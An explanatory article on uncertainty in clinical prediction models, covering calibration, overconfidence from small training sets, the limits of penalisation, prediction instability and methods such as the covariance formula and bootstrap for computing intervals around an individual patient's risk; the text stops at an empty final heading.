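# Confidence intervals and uncertainty reporting as remedies for overconfident clinical prediction models

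## What a clinical prediction model reports and what it leaves out

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, called predictors, to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Predictors can include age, a blood pressure reading, a laboratory value or a finding on a scan. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that a condition is already present, such as cancer in an ovarian tumour, and prognostic models estimate the probability of a later event, such as death within thirty days. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the field's reporting guideline. Doctors use the models to decide whom to refer, test or treat, and to tell patients what to expect.

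Most models give a single risk estimate for each patient. A risk of 0.3 looks the same whether it is based on data from 300 earlier patients or 300,000. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that models should also give a range of plausible risks. How much such a range can help with overconfident models depends first on what it describes, and the literature uses "interval" for several different things.

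### How predictors become a risk

The CRASH calculator, a web tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, uses logistic regression, the usual method. The MRC CRASH Trial Collaborators (2008), in *Predicting outcome after traumatic brain injury*, built its models from the records of 10,008 adults who had joined a drug trial within eight hours of a head injury. These records are the development dataset, the data on which researchers train a model. Six months after the injury, 37% of the patients were dead or severely disabled. The basic model has four predictors: age, the Glasgow coma score (a measure of consciousness, where lower is worse), whether the pupils react to light, and whether the patient has a major injury outside the head.

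A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while a weighted sum of predictors can come out at any value. Logistic regression therefore works on the odds. For a probability p the odds are p / (1 − p), and the model sets the logarithm of the odds equal to the weighted sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a predictor and each b is its weight, or coefficient. Training finds the coefficients that make the outcomes in the development dataset most probable. For a new patient, the software computes the sum, z, and converts it into a probability, the estimated risk, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Random forests and neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but their output is also a number between 0 and 1.

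Adding to the log odds multiplies the odds. The CRASH paper gives the example of a 26-year-old in Argentina with a coma score of 11, one reactive pupil and no major injury elsewhere, whose risk of death or severe disability at six months is 0.239. The odds are 0.239 / 0.761, or 0.314. In the model for low- and middle-income countries, each point lost on the coma score multiplies the odds by 1.42. With a score of 8, the same patient would have odds of 0.314 × 1.42³ = 0.90, or a risk of 0.47.

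The 1.42 is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.39 to 1.45. Other coefficients are estimated less precisely. The multiplier for having one reactive pupil instead of two is 2.01, with an interval from 1.59 to 2.56. The calculator computes every risk from these uncertain estimates, but a risk displayed as 0.47 without an interval doesn't show that uncertainty.

### Ranking patients and getting the risks right

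Researchers test a finished model on an evaluation dataset of patients who were not in the training data. They most often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. The evaluation dataset had 894 women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 434 and benign in 460. These women form 199,640 pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and in 91% of the pairs the woman with cancer had the higher estimated risk. A model that ranked at random would have an AUROC of 0.5.

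The AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. If every ADNEX risk were divided by 100, the same paper points out, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would come near the 10% risk at which experts often recommend advanced surgery. Calibration concerns whether the risks themselves are right, meaning that they agree with observed frequencies. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the outcome.

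Two models can rank patients almost equally well and still differ badly in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two British models of heart disease risk on 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham one of 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. It put 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the traditional 20% treatment threshold, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. A reader who saw only the AUROCs would have chosen NICE Framingham, which would lead to overtreatment. Yet studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery.

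Overconfidence is a calibration failure in which estimated risks are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify. Researchers measure it with the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a new logistic regression fitted to the evaluation dataset with the model's log odds as the only predictor. The slope is 1 when the spread of the risks is right and below 1 when the risks are too extreme. A model for coronary artery disease, tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, had a slope of 0.63. Its estimated risks were also too high on average. If the average had been correct, that slope would mean that patients with an estimated risk of 0.88 had an actual risk of about 0.78, and patients with an estimated risk of 0.12 had an actual risk of about 0.22. An interval can also be overconfident, when it is narrower than the evidence allows.

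### Four kinds of range

*First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) reports a calibration slope of 0.56, which it describes as a sign of overconfident predictions. The evaluation dataset included only 160 women, 23 of whom had the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.11 to 1.09. This is a performance confidence interval, which gives a range for how well a model does on average. The interval of 0.89 to 0.93 for ADNEX's AUROC is of the same kind. A woman cannot learn from either interval how firmly the data support her own risk estimate. Researchers could narrow both intervals by testing the same models on more women, but this would not improve any individual woman's estimate.

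The CRASH calculator is unusual in showing an uncertainty interval, a range of plausible values for one patient's risk. Riley and colleagues entered the details of a hypothetical 54-year-old. The estimated risk of death or severe disability at six months was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that range is a high risk, so a doctor who doubts the exact figure can still conclude that the patient is at high risk. They then consider an interval from 0.081 to 0.891. The best estimate could still be 0.59, but the data would be compatible with any risk from below one in ten to almost nine in ten, and it is doubtful whether anyone should base a decision on that estimate.

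The 95% in a 95% interval means different things in frequentist and Bayesian analyses. A frequentist analysis gives a confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval the same way each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true risk. A Bayesian analysis gives a credible interval, which contains the true risk with 95% probability, given the data and the assumptions made beforehand. The term "uncertainty interval" covers both.

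A prediction interval is, strictly, a range for a measurement that nobody has made yet, though papers on clinical models often use the term loosely for an uncertainty interval. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries, reports both confidence and prediction intervals. One model had an average calibration slope of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 1.02. The prediction interval, which covers the slope one might find in another country, ran from 0.45 to 1.25. It is wider because countries differ, and estimating the average from more data would not reduce those differences. The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) explain in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that, for simple samples, having four times as many people roughly halves the width of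 a confidence interval but leaves a prediction interval almost unchanged.

A prediction interval is useful for a slope or a blood pressure, but it conveys almost no information about a yes/no outcome. The 54-year-old's outcome at six months is coded 1 for death or severe disability and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 1 would be right 59% of the time and a prediction of 0 would be right 41% of the time, so a 95% prediction interval must run from 0 to 1, which only restates the possible outcomes. The same holds for every risk between 0.05 and 0.95. Outside those limits the interval can shrink to a single value, but it then conveys less than the risk did. Imrey and Dawid call the use of intervals for such yes/no predictions "fundamentally misconceived".

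A prediction set is a list of possible diagnoses or outcomes, constructed to contain the true one with a stated frequency, such as 90%. For a yes/no outcome, the list can hardly be more than "yes", "no" or "yes or no", and it has the same difficulty. Prediction sets are more useful when there are many possibilities. For example, an ovarian tumour could be benign, borderline, early invasive, advanced invasive or a metastasis from elsewhere, and a list of "borderline or early invasive" rules out three of those five.

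### Chance and ignorance

Suppose researchers had followed a million patients with exactly the same entries as the 54-year-old and found that 59% did badly. The uncertainty interval would be extremely narrow, but the patient's family still would not know whether the patient would do well, because 41% of such patients do and the model has no information that distinguishes them from the rest.

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the outcome itself, which is why two patients with the same predictor values can fare differently. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the risk. The width of an uncertainty interval reflects only epistemic uncertainty, while aleatoric uncertainty is larger the further the risk is from 0 and 1. If the interval is 0.49 to 0.51, researchers know the risk almost exactly but can hardly predict whether the patient will have the outcome. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues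 (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, attribute epistemic uncertainty to the limited training sample, the modeller's choices, and differences between the training data and the place of use. The usual interval reflects only the limited sample.

Hart and colleagues, critics of statistical tools that predict violent reoffending, confused uncertainty about a probability with uncertainty about a single outcome. They illustrated their case with a card game that a player wins three times in four. They put a sample size of one into a standard formula for confidence intervals and concluded that the chance of winning a single deal had a margin from 12% to 99%. But the composition of the pack fixes that chance at exactly 75%, so there is no uncertainty about it for an interval to express. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, replies that the success rate on one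 deal will be either 0 or 100%, and that no confidence interval usefully describes this.

A doctor who tells a patient that 30 of 100 people like them will die within five years has already conveyed that the patient's outcome is uncertain. To present an uncertainty interval, the doctor must also explain that the estimate of 30 is itself uncertain, which is a different idea and harder to explain.

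### What "the risk of an individual" can mean

Imrey and Dawid show that a narrower interval does not get closer to a risk that belongs to the individual patient, in the way that repeated weighing gets closer to the patient's weight. Suppose everybody in one population has a 60% risk of some event, while in another population 60% of people are certain to have the event and 40% are certain to escape it. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the probability is 0.36 that both have the event, 0.48 that exactly one does, and 0.16 that neither does. With only one outcome per person, the populations cannot be distinguished, however large the dataset. Records of many months of migraines or seizures would soon separate people at steady moderate risk from people who always or never have attacks, but death at six months cannot be observed repeatedly in the same patient.

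A clinical prediction model estimates how often an outcome occurs in a group. Barreñada and colleagues define this estimate as the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values, and Imrey and Dawid call it an "individualized" risk to distinguish it from an individual risk. Sealed Envelope, which provides the online CRASH calculator, notes that the calculator's predictions are based on the average outcome in adult patients.

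Every patient, however, belongs to many groups. The 54-year-old may also be a smoker, a cyclist and a patient of a particular hospital, and each description puts them in a group with its own frequency. This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn described in 1866. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, recounts how Lemeshow and colleagues applied two models of death in intensive care to the same 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and their estimates differed by only 0.01 on average, but for 19.8% of the patients they differed by more than 20 percentage points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they had only three in common.

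Stern concludes that patients have no true risk for a model to estimate. Some of the disagreement between models may be estimation error, which this kind of comparison cannot separate out, but models with different predictors would disagree even with unlimited data. Calibration cannot show which model is right either. In Dawid's example, it rains every other day, and a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every evening is well calibrated, but so is one who gives 0% or 100% and is always right. Adding predictors does not solve the problem, because fewer and fewer people match the patient until only the patient is left.

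Dawid's own answer is less drastic than Stern's. If two forecasters are limited to the same information, and their forecasts are calibrated in every subgroup that information can identify, the forecasts must agree in the long run. An uncertainty interval therefore has a meaningful target, the risk given stated information, even if "the" risk of a person is not meaningful. The CRASH calculator, for example, has a second version that adds the findings of a CT scan. For a patient who has had the scan, the estimated risk with the findings can fall outside the interval around the estimate without them, although neither estimate is mistaken.

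## Why small training sets produce unstable and overconfident predictions

A patient's risk given a stated set of information is a fixed number, but a developer has to estimate it from whichever patients happen to be in the development dataset. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes every model as one of a "multiverse" of models that the same procedure would have produced from other samples of the same size. These models could give the same patient very different risk estimates, a problem called instability. Small samples also tend to make models overconfident. Both problems arise from chance patterns in the data, but a method that corrects one can leave the other in place.

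### How chance gets into the coefficients

Suppose a gene variant has no connection with a disease. A researcher recruits 100 people, 50 with the disease and 50 who carry the variant. On average, 25 of the carriers would be ill, but in about one sample in three, chance alone puts the count off by three or more. If 28 carriers are ill, the odds of disease are 28/22 among carriers and 22/28 among everyone else, so the variant seems to multiply the odds by 1.62. In a sample of 10,000 people, an equally common error distorts the odds by only about 4%.

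Nothing in the data shows that the 1.62 arose by chance. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method for logistic regression, picks the coefficients that best fit the data. The correct coefficient for the variant is zero, but a nonzero coefficient fits these 100 people slightly better, so the method picks that instead. Each additional predictor adds another chance pattern to fit. *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) defines overfitting as capturing such chance patterns along with the real associations.

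Errors in different coefficients widen the spread of predicted risks rather than cancelling out. A useless predictor raises some patients' log odds and lowers others' whether its weight is +0.3 or −0.3, so either weight leaves the patients' predicted risks further apart than they should be.

Maximum likelihood also biases coefficients away from zero. This is easiest to see in a dataset so small that some weighted sum of the predictors happens to separate the ill from the healthy perfectly. Doubling all the coefficients then moves the fitted risks of the ill closer to 1 and those of the healthy closer to 0, which makes the observed outcomes more probable. Each further doubling improves the fit again, so no finite coefficients fit best. Without perfect separation, the best-fitting coefficients are finite but often too far from zero.

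Sur and Candès (2018), in *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression*, worked out the size of this bias for models with many predictors. In one of their simulations, with 4,000 observations and 800 predictors, the estimated coefficients were about 1.5 times their true values. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 turns a risk of 0.80 into 0.89 and a risk of 0.20 into 0.11. The usual formula also understated how much the coefficients varied. For predictors with no effect, it gives a standard deviation of 2.66, but the actual value was about 4.75, so a confidence interval based on the formula would be much too narrow.

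Few clinical models have 800 predictors, but the theory depends on the ratio of predictors to observations, which is the same for 20 predictors in 100 patients. The bias shrinks as the number of patients per predictor grows. *Finite sample rates for logistic regression with small noise or few samples* (2023) cites an earlier simulation by Nemes and colleagues in which the upward bias was also largest in the smallest samples.

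### From exaggerated coefficients to extreme risks

This overconfidence is not visible in the development dataset. A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 there, because the fitting already scales the log odds to match those data best. In new patients, the real associations captured by the model still help predict the outcome, but the chance ones do not, so the log odds are more spread out than the outcomes justify and the slope falls below 1.

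If a model has a calibration slope of 0.7 and no other error, an estimated risk of 0.90 corresponds to a true risk of about 0.82. The estimate has odds of 9 and log odds of 2.20, and multiplying the log odds by 0.7 gives 1.54, which converts to 0.82. Likewise, an estimated risk of 0.10 corresponds to about 0.18. An estimated risk of 0.50 does not change, because its log odds are zero. In relative terms, the error is largest at the extremes. For example, a patient with an estimated risk of 1 in 100 has a true risk of about 1 in 26.

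A formula that van Houwelingen and le Cessie published in 1990 gives a rough idea of how far the slope will fall:

S = (χ² − df) / χ²

Here χ² measures how much better the model fits the development dataset than a model with no predictors, and df is the number of coefficients the developer considered, including any later dropped. A useless predictor raises χ² by about 1 on average through chance alone, so subtracting df removes the part of the fit expected from chance. Suppose ten predictors genuinely contribute 90 to χ² and chance adds 10. Then χ² is 100 and S is (100 − 10)/100 = 0.90. With a third of the patients, the genuine part shrinks to 30, χ² is 40, and S is 0.75. Predictors that carried about a third of the information would have the same effect in the full sample. If the developer keeps all the patients but adds ten useless predictors, χ² is 110 and S is 0.82. Few patients, many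 predictors and a weak signal all increase the share of the fit that comes from chance.

### The Riley and Collins simulation

A model with a perfect calibration slope across a population can still be badly wrong about individuals. Measuring those errors requires knowing each person's true risk, which can't be observed in real data. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) therefore uses a simulated population in which half the people have the outcome. Each person's true log odds of the outcome equal the value of a single predictor, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Ranking people by this predictor gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Each person also has values for ten noise variables unrelated to the outcome.

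The researchers drew a development dataset, trained a lasso logistic regression on all eleven variables, and used the model to estimate the risks of 100,000 other people from the same population. The lasso penalises large coefficients and can set some of them to exactly zero. The researchers ran this procedure 1,000 times for each of the training sizes 50, 100, 385, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. A sample of 385 is the smallest that estimates the overall risk to within 0.05.

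Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability, running from the population down to the individual.

| Level | What should agree between models | What the simulation found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mean | The average estimated risk | 95% of models between 0.36 and 0.64 with 50 patients, 0.42 and 0.58 with 100, 0.49 and 0.51 with 5,000 |
| 2. Distribution | The shape and spread of the risks, and with them the calibration curve | Curves widely scattered with 100 patients, more stable from 385 |
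| 3. Subgroups | The average risk in a group, here people whose real predictor is below −1 | Mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 with 100 patients |
| 4. Individuals | One person's estimated risk | From 0.14 to 0.85 with 100 patients, for a person whose true risk is about 0.5 |

For the fourth level, Riley and Collins followed the same nine individuals, with true risks from 0.1 to 0.9, through all six training sizes. With 50 or 100 patients, most of the nine had estimates ranging from 0 to 1. The spread narrowed as the training sets grew, but they still call the individual instability at 385 patients "quite remarkable", even though the average and the calibration curves had largely settled by then. At 5,000 patients there was little spread left, although the person with a true risk of 0.5 could still receive an estimate about 0.1 too high or too low.

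The widest of these ranges run from the lowest to the highest of 1,000 models, and a developer would be unlikely to get a model at either extreme. The simulation's conditions are otherwise favorable, because there is one strong predictor, the regression has the correct form, and the new patients come from the same population as the training patients.

In the same paper, Riley and Collins also used real data from GUSTO-I, a dataset of 40,830 people with heart attacks, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. The patients' true risks were unknown, so they retrained each model on resampled versions of its own development dataset and compared the predictions with the original model's. When they used all the patients and seven predictors, the predicted risks differed from the original by 0.0027 on average. With 300 patients and 21 deaths, the average difference was 0.03, and a patient with an original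 predicted risk of 0.5 could get anything from 0.1 to 0.8 from the retrained models.

Adding predictors increased the instability. In samples of 752 patients, the average difference for a lasso model rose from 0.019 with seven predictors to 0.029 after the researchers added 20 noise variables. For a random forest trained on 752 patients with the software's default settings, the average difference was 0.047, and patients with an original risk of 0.1 received risks between 0 and 0.5. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced the average difference to 0.019. Many users never change this setting, but it had a larger effect than the 20 noise variables.

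### Does penalisation cure the problem?

Developers commonly use the lasso to reduce overfitting, but the predictions in the simulation were still unstable with it. Penalisation is nonetheless well motivated, because it adds a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, so a predictor gets a large coefficient only if it improves the fit enough to offset the penalty. Ridge regression, the main alternative to the lasso, shrinks all the coefficients without removing any. A tuning parameter, λ, sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually choose it by cross-validation, training the model on part of the data, testing it on the rest, and keeping the λ that predicts best.

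Shrinkage improves calibration on average. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* compared methods in a setting based on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 events and nine predictors. All the shrinkage methods were better calibrated than maximum likelihood, though ridge regression tended to overcorrect and produce predicted risks that were too moderate.

But a developer has only one dataset, and a method that works well on average may still work badly on that one. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 60 scenarios, with training sets of 30 to 5,000 patients and 1,000 datasets per scenario. Shrinkage brought the typical calibration slope closer to the ideal of 1 but usually made it vary more between datasets. With five uncorrelated predictors, an even split of outcomes and 100 patients, the slope was typically off by a factor of about 1.46 under maximum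 likelihood, 1.42 under ridge and 1.38 under the lasso. With 30 patients, it was off by a factor of about 9 under ridge and 3.5 under maximum likelihood.

They also compared the shrinkage each method applied with the shrinkage each dataset needed, and the correlation was typically negative. The formula for S suggests why. When a sample exaggerates the associations by chance, χ² is large and S is close to 1, so the coefficients that most need shrinking are shrunk the least. When a sample understates the associations by chance, the method shrinks coefficients that were already too small. The exception was Firth's correction, which removes the small-sample bias of maximum likelihood and has no λ to tune. It made the slopes less variable and shrank the coefficients more when they needed more shrinkage, but its effect was small.

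Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, reached a similar result with five real predictors and 15 noise variables. In their smallest samples, which had 100 patients, some methods gave calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. A slope near 0 means that the estimated risks have almost no relation to the outcome, and a slope of 5 means that they are far too close to the average risk. In large samples, most slopes were between about 0.8 and 1.2.

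Riley and colleagues attribute the problem to uncertainty in the penalty, which the developer must estimate from the same limited data. A weak signal adds to that uncertainty. They trained one model on 262 patients, with seven predictors that explained 23% of the variation in later blood pressure. The best estimate of the shrinkage factor, the number by which to multiply the coefficients, was 0.94, but the 95% interval ran from 0.77 to 1.18, so it was unclear whether the coefficients should shrink or grow. A model of lung function in 654 children explained 81% of the variation, and its interval was 0.96 to 1.04. Even with only 20 of the children, the interval was roughly 0.9 to 1.1. Models of yes/no outcomes rarely have such a strong signal.

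Better tuning can remove only part of this. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) simulated a developer who knows every patient's true risk and can pick the best λ for each dataset. The best λ still varied substantially between small datasets because it depends on chance variation in each sample.

*Think before you shrink* (2023) divides a study of 21,570 people into subsets of 50 and 200 and tests alternatives to the standard penalisation methods, which apply one penalty to every predictor. A separate penalty for a predictor that may have a larger effect than the others, such as treatment, can improve accuracy and calibration, but it made little difference when all the true effects were the same size. Penalisation is still worth using because it reduces overconfidence on average, though it does much less for instability. In Riley and Collins's simulation, the lasso had a smaller average error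 than an unpenalised model, but the size of the error varied more from one training set to the next.

### Cardiovascular risk with 10,000 patients

Many published models are trained on thousands of patients rather than a few hundred. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020) tested larger samples in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, using the records of British general practices. They drew a random sample from almost 1.9 million women, used it to train a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk with nine predictors, and applied the model to 387,557 other women. They did this 1,000 times for each sample size. They also did the same for men, whose results were slightly more stable. For each woman, they recorded the range that contained the middle 90% of her estimates. The table gives the median width of that range, in percentage points, for women grouped by their risk under a model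 trained on the whole population.

| Women in the training sample | Risk 4–5% | Risk 9–10% | Risk 14–15% | Risk 19–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,434 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 21.9 | 29.2 |
| 2,954 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

With 10,000 women, the width of the range was about half the risk. Models in use have been trained on samples this size or smaller. The American Pooled Cohort Equations, for example, used 9,098 white women and 2,641 African American women.

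This instability would change some patients' treatment. UK guidance made patients eligible for statins at a risk of 10%. Of the women whose risk was 14 to 15%, a model trained on 1,434 women would put 27% below that threshold. Training on 10,000 women reduced the figure to 2.5%, and training on 50,000 reduced it to 0.01%. Pate and colleagues fixed the list of predictors in advance, so their ranges do not include the variation added when developers use the data to select predictors, as they often do.

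### A good AUROC with unstable risks

The AUROC barely changed as the predictions became less stable. When the training sample shrank from 100,000 to 1,434 women, the median AUROC (in a version for outcomes that occur over time) fell only from 0.868 to 0.857, while the range for a woman with a risk of 9 to 10% grew from 1.6 to 14.4 percentage points.

The AUROC can miss this instability because it measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients. Many pairs consist of people whose risks are far apart, such as a 70-year-old smoker and a healthy 30-year-old, and only a very large error would reverse their order. The pairs that do get reversed mostly consist of people with similar risks, and even ranking those pairs by their true risks would match their outcomes little more than half the time. A model can therefore change a woman's predicted risk from 7% to 13% with little effect on the AUROC.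 Developers also can't find the stable models by picking those with the highest AUROC. When Pate and colleagues kept only the top third by AUROC of their models trained on 10,000 women, the ranges of predicted risk narrowed by less than a fifth.

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model on the same 6,087 people with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The models had similar AUROCs, all between 0.81 and 0.84, but one patient's predicted risk was 0.36 under logistic regression, 0.37 under a neural network and 0.03 under a random forest. The random forest's poor calibration accounts for part of that gap, but well-calibrated models also disagreed about patients near the 2% threshold for further testing.

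A model's AUROC also varies between hospitals and countries, and this variation is easy to confuse with the effects of a small training set. Riley and Collins tested the effect of the training sample by retraining a lasso model on resampled data from 752 heart attack patients, and its AUROC ranged from about 0.74 to 0.79. van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) studied finished models used in new settings in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*. Across 469 models, a model's AUROC typically varied by around 0.05 between settings, so a model with an average of 0.7 could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8 in a new one. This variation comes from differences in patients, care and record-keeping, so a larger training sample from the original setting would not remove it.

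### Retraining on the same patients

Retraining a neural network on the same patients can also change its predictions. Training starts from random weights and processes the patients in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Many solutions fit about equally well, and a different seed can lead to a different one. Logistic regression has a single best fit, which a standard solver finds every time.

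In *Diagnostics for individual-level prediction instability in machine learning for healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) compared how much predictions vary with the training sample and with the random seed. They simulated patients with five predictors, three of which affected the outcome, and trained each type of model 100 times on fresh samples and 100 times on one fixed sample with only the seed changed. The table gives the average width of the range that contained 95% of each patient's risk estimates, for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

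| Model | 500 patients, new samples | 500 patients, new seeds only | 5,000 patients, new samples | 5,000 patients, new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.389 | 0.107 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

Standard performance measures hardly separated these models. With 5,000 patients, all of them classified about 74% of people correctly.

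Miller and Blume describe the instability from seeds as comparable to that from resampling the data. Their figures support this better for 5,000 patients than for 500. With 500 patients, changing the seed produced ranges only about 28% as wide as changing the patients did. With 5,000, the ranges were 54% as wide for the smaller network and 60% as wide for the larger one. More data reduced the variation from sampling much faster than the variation from seeds.

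The fitting method can matter as much as the type of model. Miller and Blume trained a logistic regression with stochastic gradient descent, a step-by-step method common for neural networks. Changing only the random seed gave a range of 0.083 with 500 patients and 0.105 with 5,000. The best fit is unique, so this spread must come from the training procedure, and training on ten times as many patients did not reduce it.

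The effect on decisions was concentrated near the threshold, a risk of about 0.53 in this simulation. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, two networks trained on different samples of 500 patients disagreed about the decision 37% to 40% of the time, compared with 6% to 8% for two networks trained on the same 500 patients with different seeds.

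## How to compute an interval for one patient's risk

A developer has only one dataset and must use it to estimate how much a patient's predicted risk would vary if the model were trained on other datasets. For a standard regression, developers can use a formula. For other models, they resample the data, sample coefficients from a Bayesian posterior distribution, or compare the predictions of several versions of a neural network. All of these methods aim to quantify estimation uncertainty, which comes from training on a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

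### The covariance matrix

When software fits a logistic regression, it also computes the covariance matrix of the coefficients. This is a square table with the variance of each coefficient (its squared standard error) on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. A covariance describes whether two coefficients tend to err in the same direction. The standard error of a patient's log odds, z, follows from this table:

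SE(z) = √(xᵀCx)

C is the covariance matrix, and x is the list of the patient's predictor values, with a 1 in front for the intercept. In a model with one predictor, the expression under the root is

Var(b₀) + x² Var(b₁) + 2x Cov(b₀, b₁)

Suppose the predictor is age, measured in decades from the average. If the standard errors of b₀ and b₁ are 0.20 and 0.15 and their covariance is zero, SE(z) is 0.20 for a patient of average age and 0.49 for someone 30 years older. Patients who are unusual for the development dataset therefore tend to get wider intervals.

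The 95% limits for the log odds are z ± 1.96 × SE(z), and the last step is to convert each limit into a risk. Suppose a patient has an estimated risk of 0.24 and an SE(z) of 0.65. The log odds are −1.15 and the margin is 1.27, so the limits are −2.43 and 0.12, which convert to risks of about 0.08 and 0.53. With 80 times as many patients of the same kinds, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √80, or about nine, and the interval would be about 0.21 to 0.27.

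The first of these intervals is lopsided, extending 0.16 below the estimate and 0.29 above it. A symmetric interval calculated directly on the risk scale would run from 0.01 to 0.47. For a patient with an estimated risk of 0.05 and the same SE(z), the symmetric interval's lower limit would be negative, which is impossible for a risk.

Riley and colleagues mention the CRASH model as suited to this method. Their interval for a 54-year-old patient, 0.477 to 0.693 around a risk of 0.59, is roughly symmetric on the log-odds scale, as the formula would produce. It extends about 0.45 in each direction, which implies an SE(z) of about 0.23.

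*Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual estimate of C for logistic regression. In this estimate, each patient in the development dataset contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the patient's estimated risk. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so when the outcome is rare, the coefficients can be uncertain even with thousands of patients.

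The formula assumes that the model's predictors were fixed in advance. If a developer tries 30 predictors and keeps the best eight, the covariance matrix is calculated as if those eight had been the only candidates, so the interval is too narrow. In an early study cited by Riley and Collins, Altman and Andersen repeated the selection of predictors for a survival model on resampled data and obtained markedly wider intervals than those calculated from the final model alone. Sur and Candès showed that even without selection, the formula can understate the uncertainty when the number of predictors is large relative to the number of patients.

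Penalised models such as the lasso need a different method because the penalty biases the coefficients towards zero. An interval centred on a biased estimate can miss the true value even if its width is right.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses the development dataset as a stand-in for the population. It draws patients "with replacement", meaning that each patient goes back into the pool before the next draw. A bootstrap sample of 500 from 500 patients contains some of them two or three times and leaves out about 37%. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* recommends a procedure along these lines:

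1. Estimate the risk of every patient in the development dataset with the finished model.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size as the development dataset.
3. Build a new model on that sample, repeating every step of the original procedure.
4. Estimate the risks of the original patients with the new model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Collect each patient's risks and summarise how much they vary.

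For a 95% interval, the developer sorts a patient's bootstrap risks and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With 200 models, only about five risks lie beyond each limit, so the limits are rather rough, and using more models makes them more stable. For a new patient, the developer gets a risk estimate from each saved model, without further training.

The third step takes the most work. A developer who chose predictors by backward elimination has to run the elimination again in every sample, and one who tuned a lasso by cross-validation has to cross-validate again. Riley and Collins also bootstrapped a random forest whose developer had set aside some of the 752 patients to correct its calibration. They repeated that split in every round. The average instability was higher than for a forest trained on all 752 patients, because each forest was trained on fewer patients and the correction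 was also unstable. Some decisions are difficult to automate, such as choosing the shape of the curve for age after looking at a graph. Leaving them out of the repetitions is a practical compromise, but the interval then omits the uncertainty they add.

A prediction instability plot shows the results for all patients at once. The horizontal axis is the risk from the original model and the vertical axis is the risk from the bootstrap models, so each patient appears as a vertical column of points. If every bootstrap model gave the same risks as the original, all the points would lie on the diagonal. Developers can add smoothed lines through the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which show how wide the intervals are at each level of risk.

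The mean absolute prediction error, or MAPE, reduces a patient's column to one number:

MAPE = (|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

Here p is the original risk, p₁ to p_B are the bootstrap risks, and B is the number of bootstrap models. If the original risk is 0.20 and four bootstrap models give 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, the absolute differences are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, and the MAPE is their average, 0.10. This version of the measure is the average error the original model would have made if each bootstrap model had been correct. Despite its name, it doesn't involve the patient's true risk. Averaging the MAPE over patients can hide the worst cases. In Riley and Collins's heart attack model trained on 300 patients, the average MAPE was 0.03, but for one patient it reached 0.17.

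### One patient, two training sets

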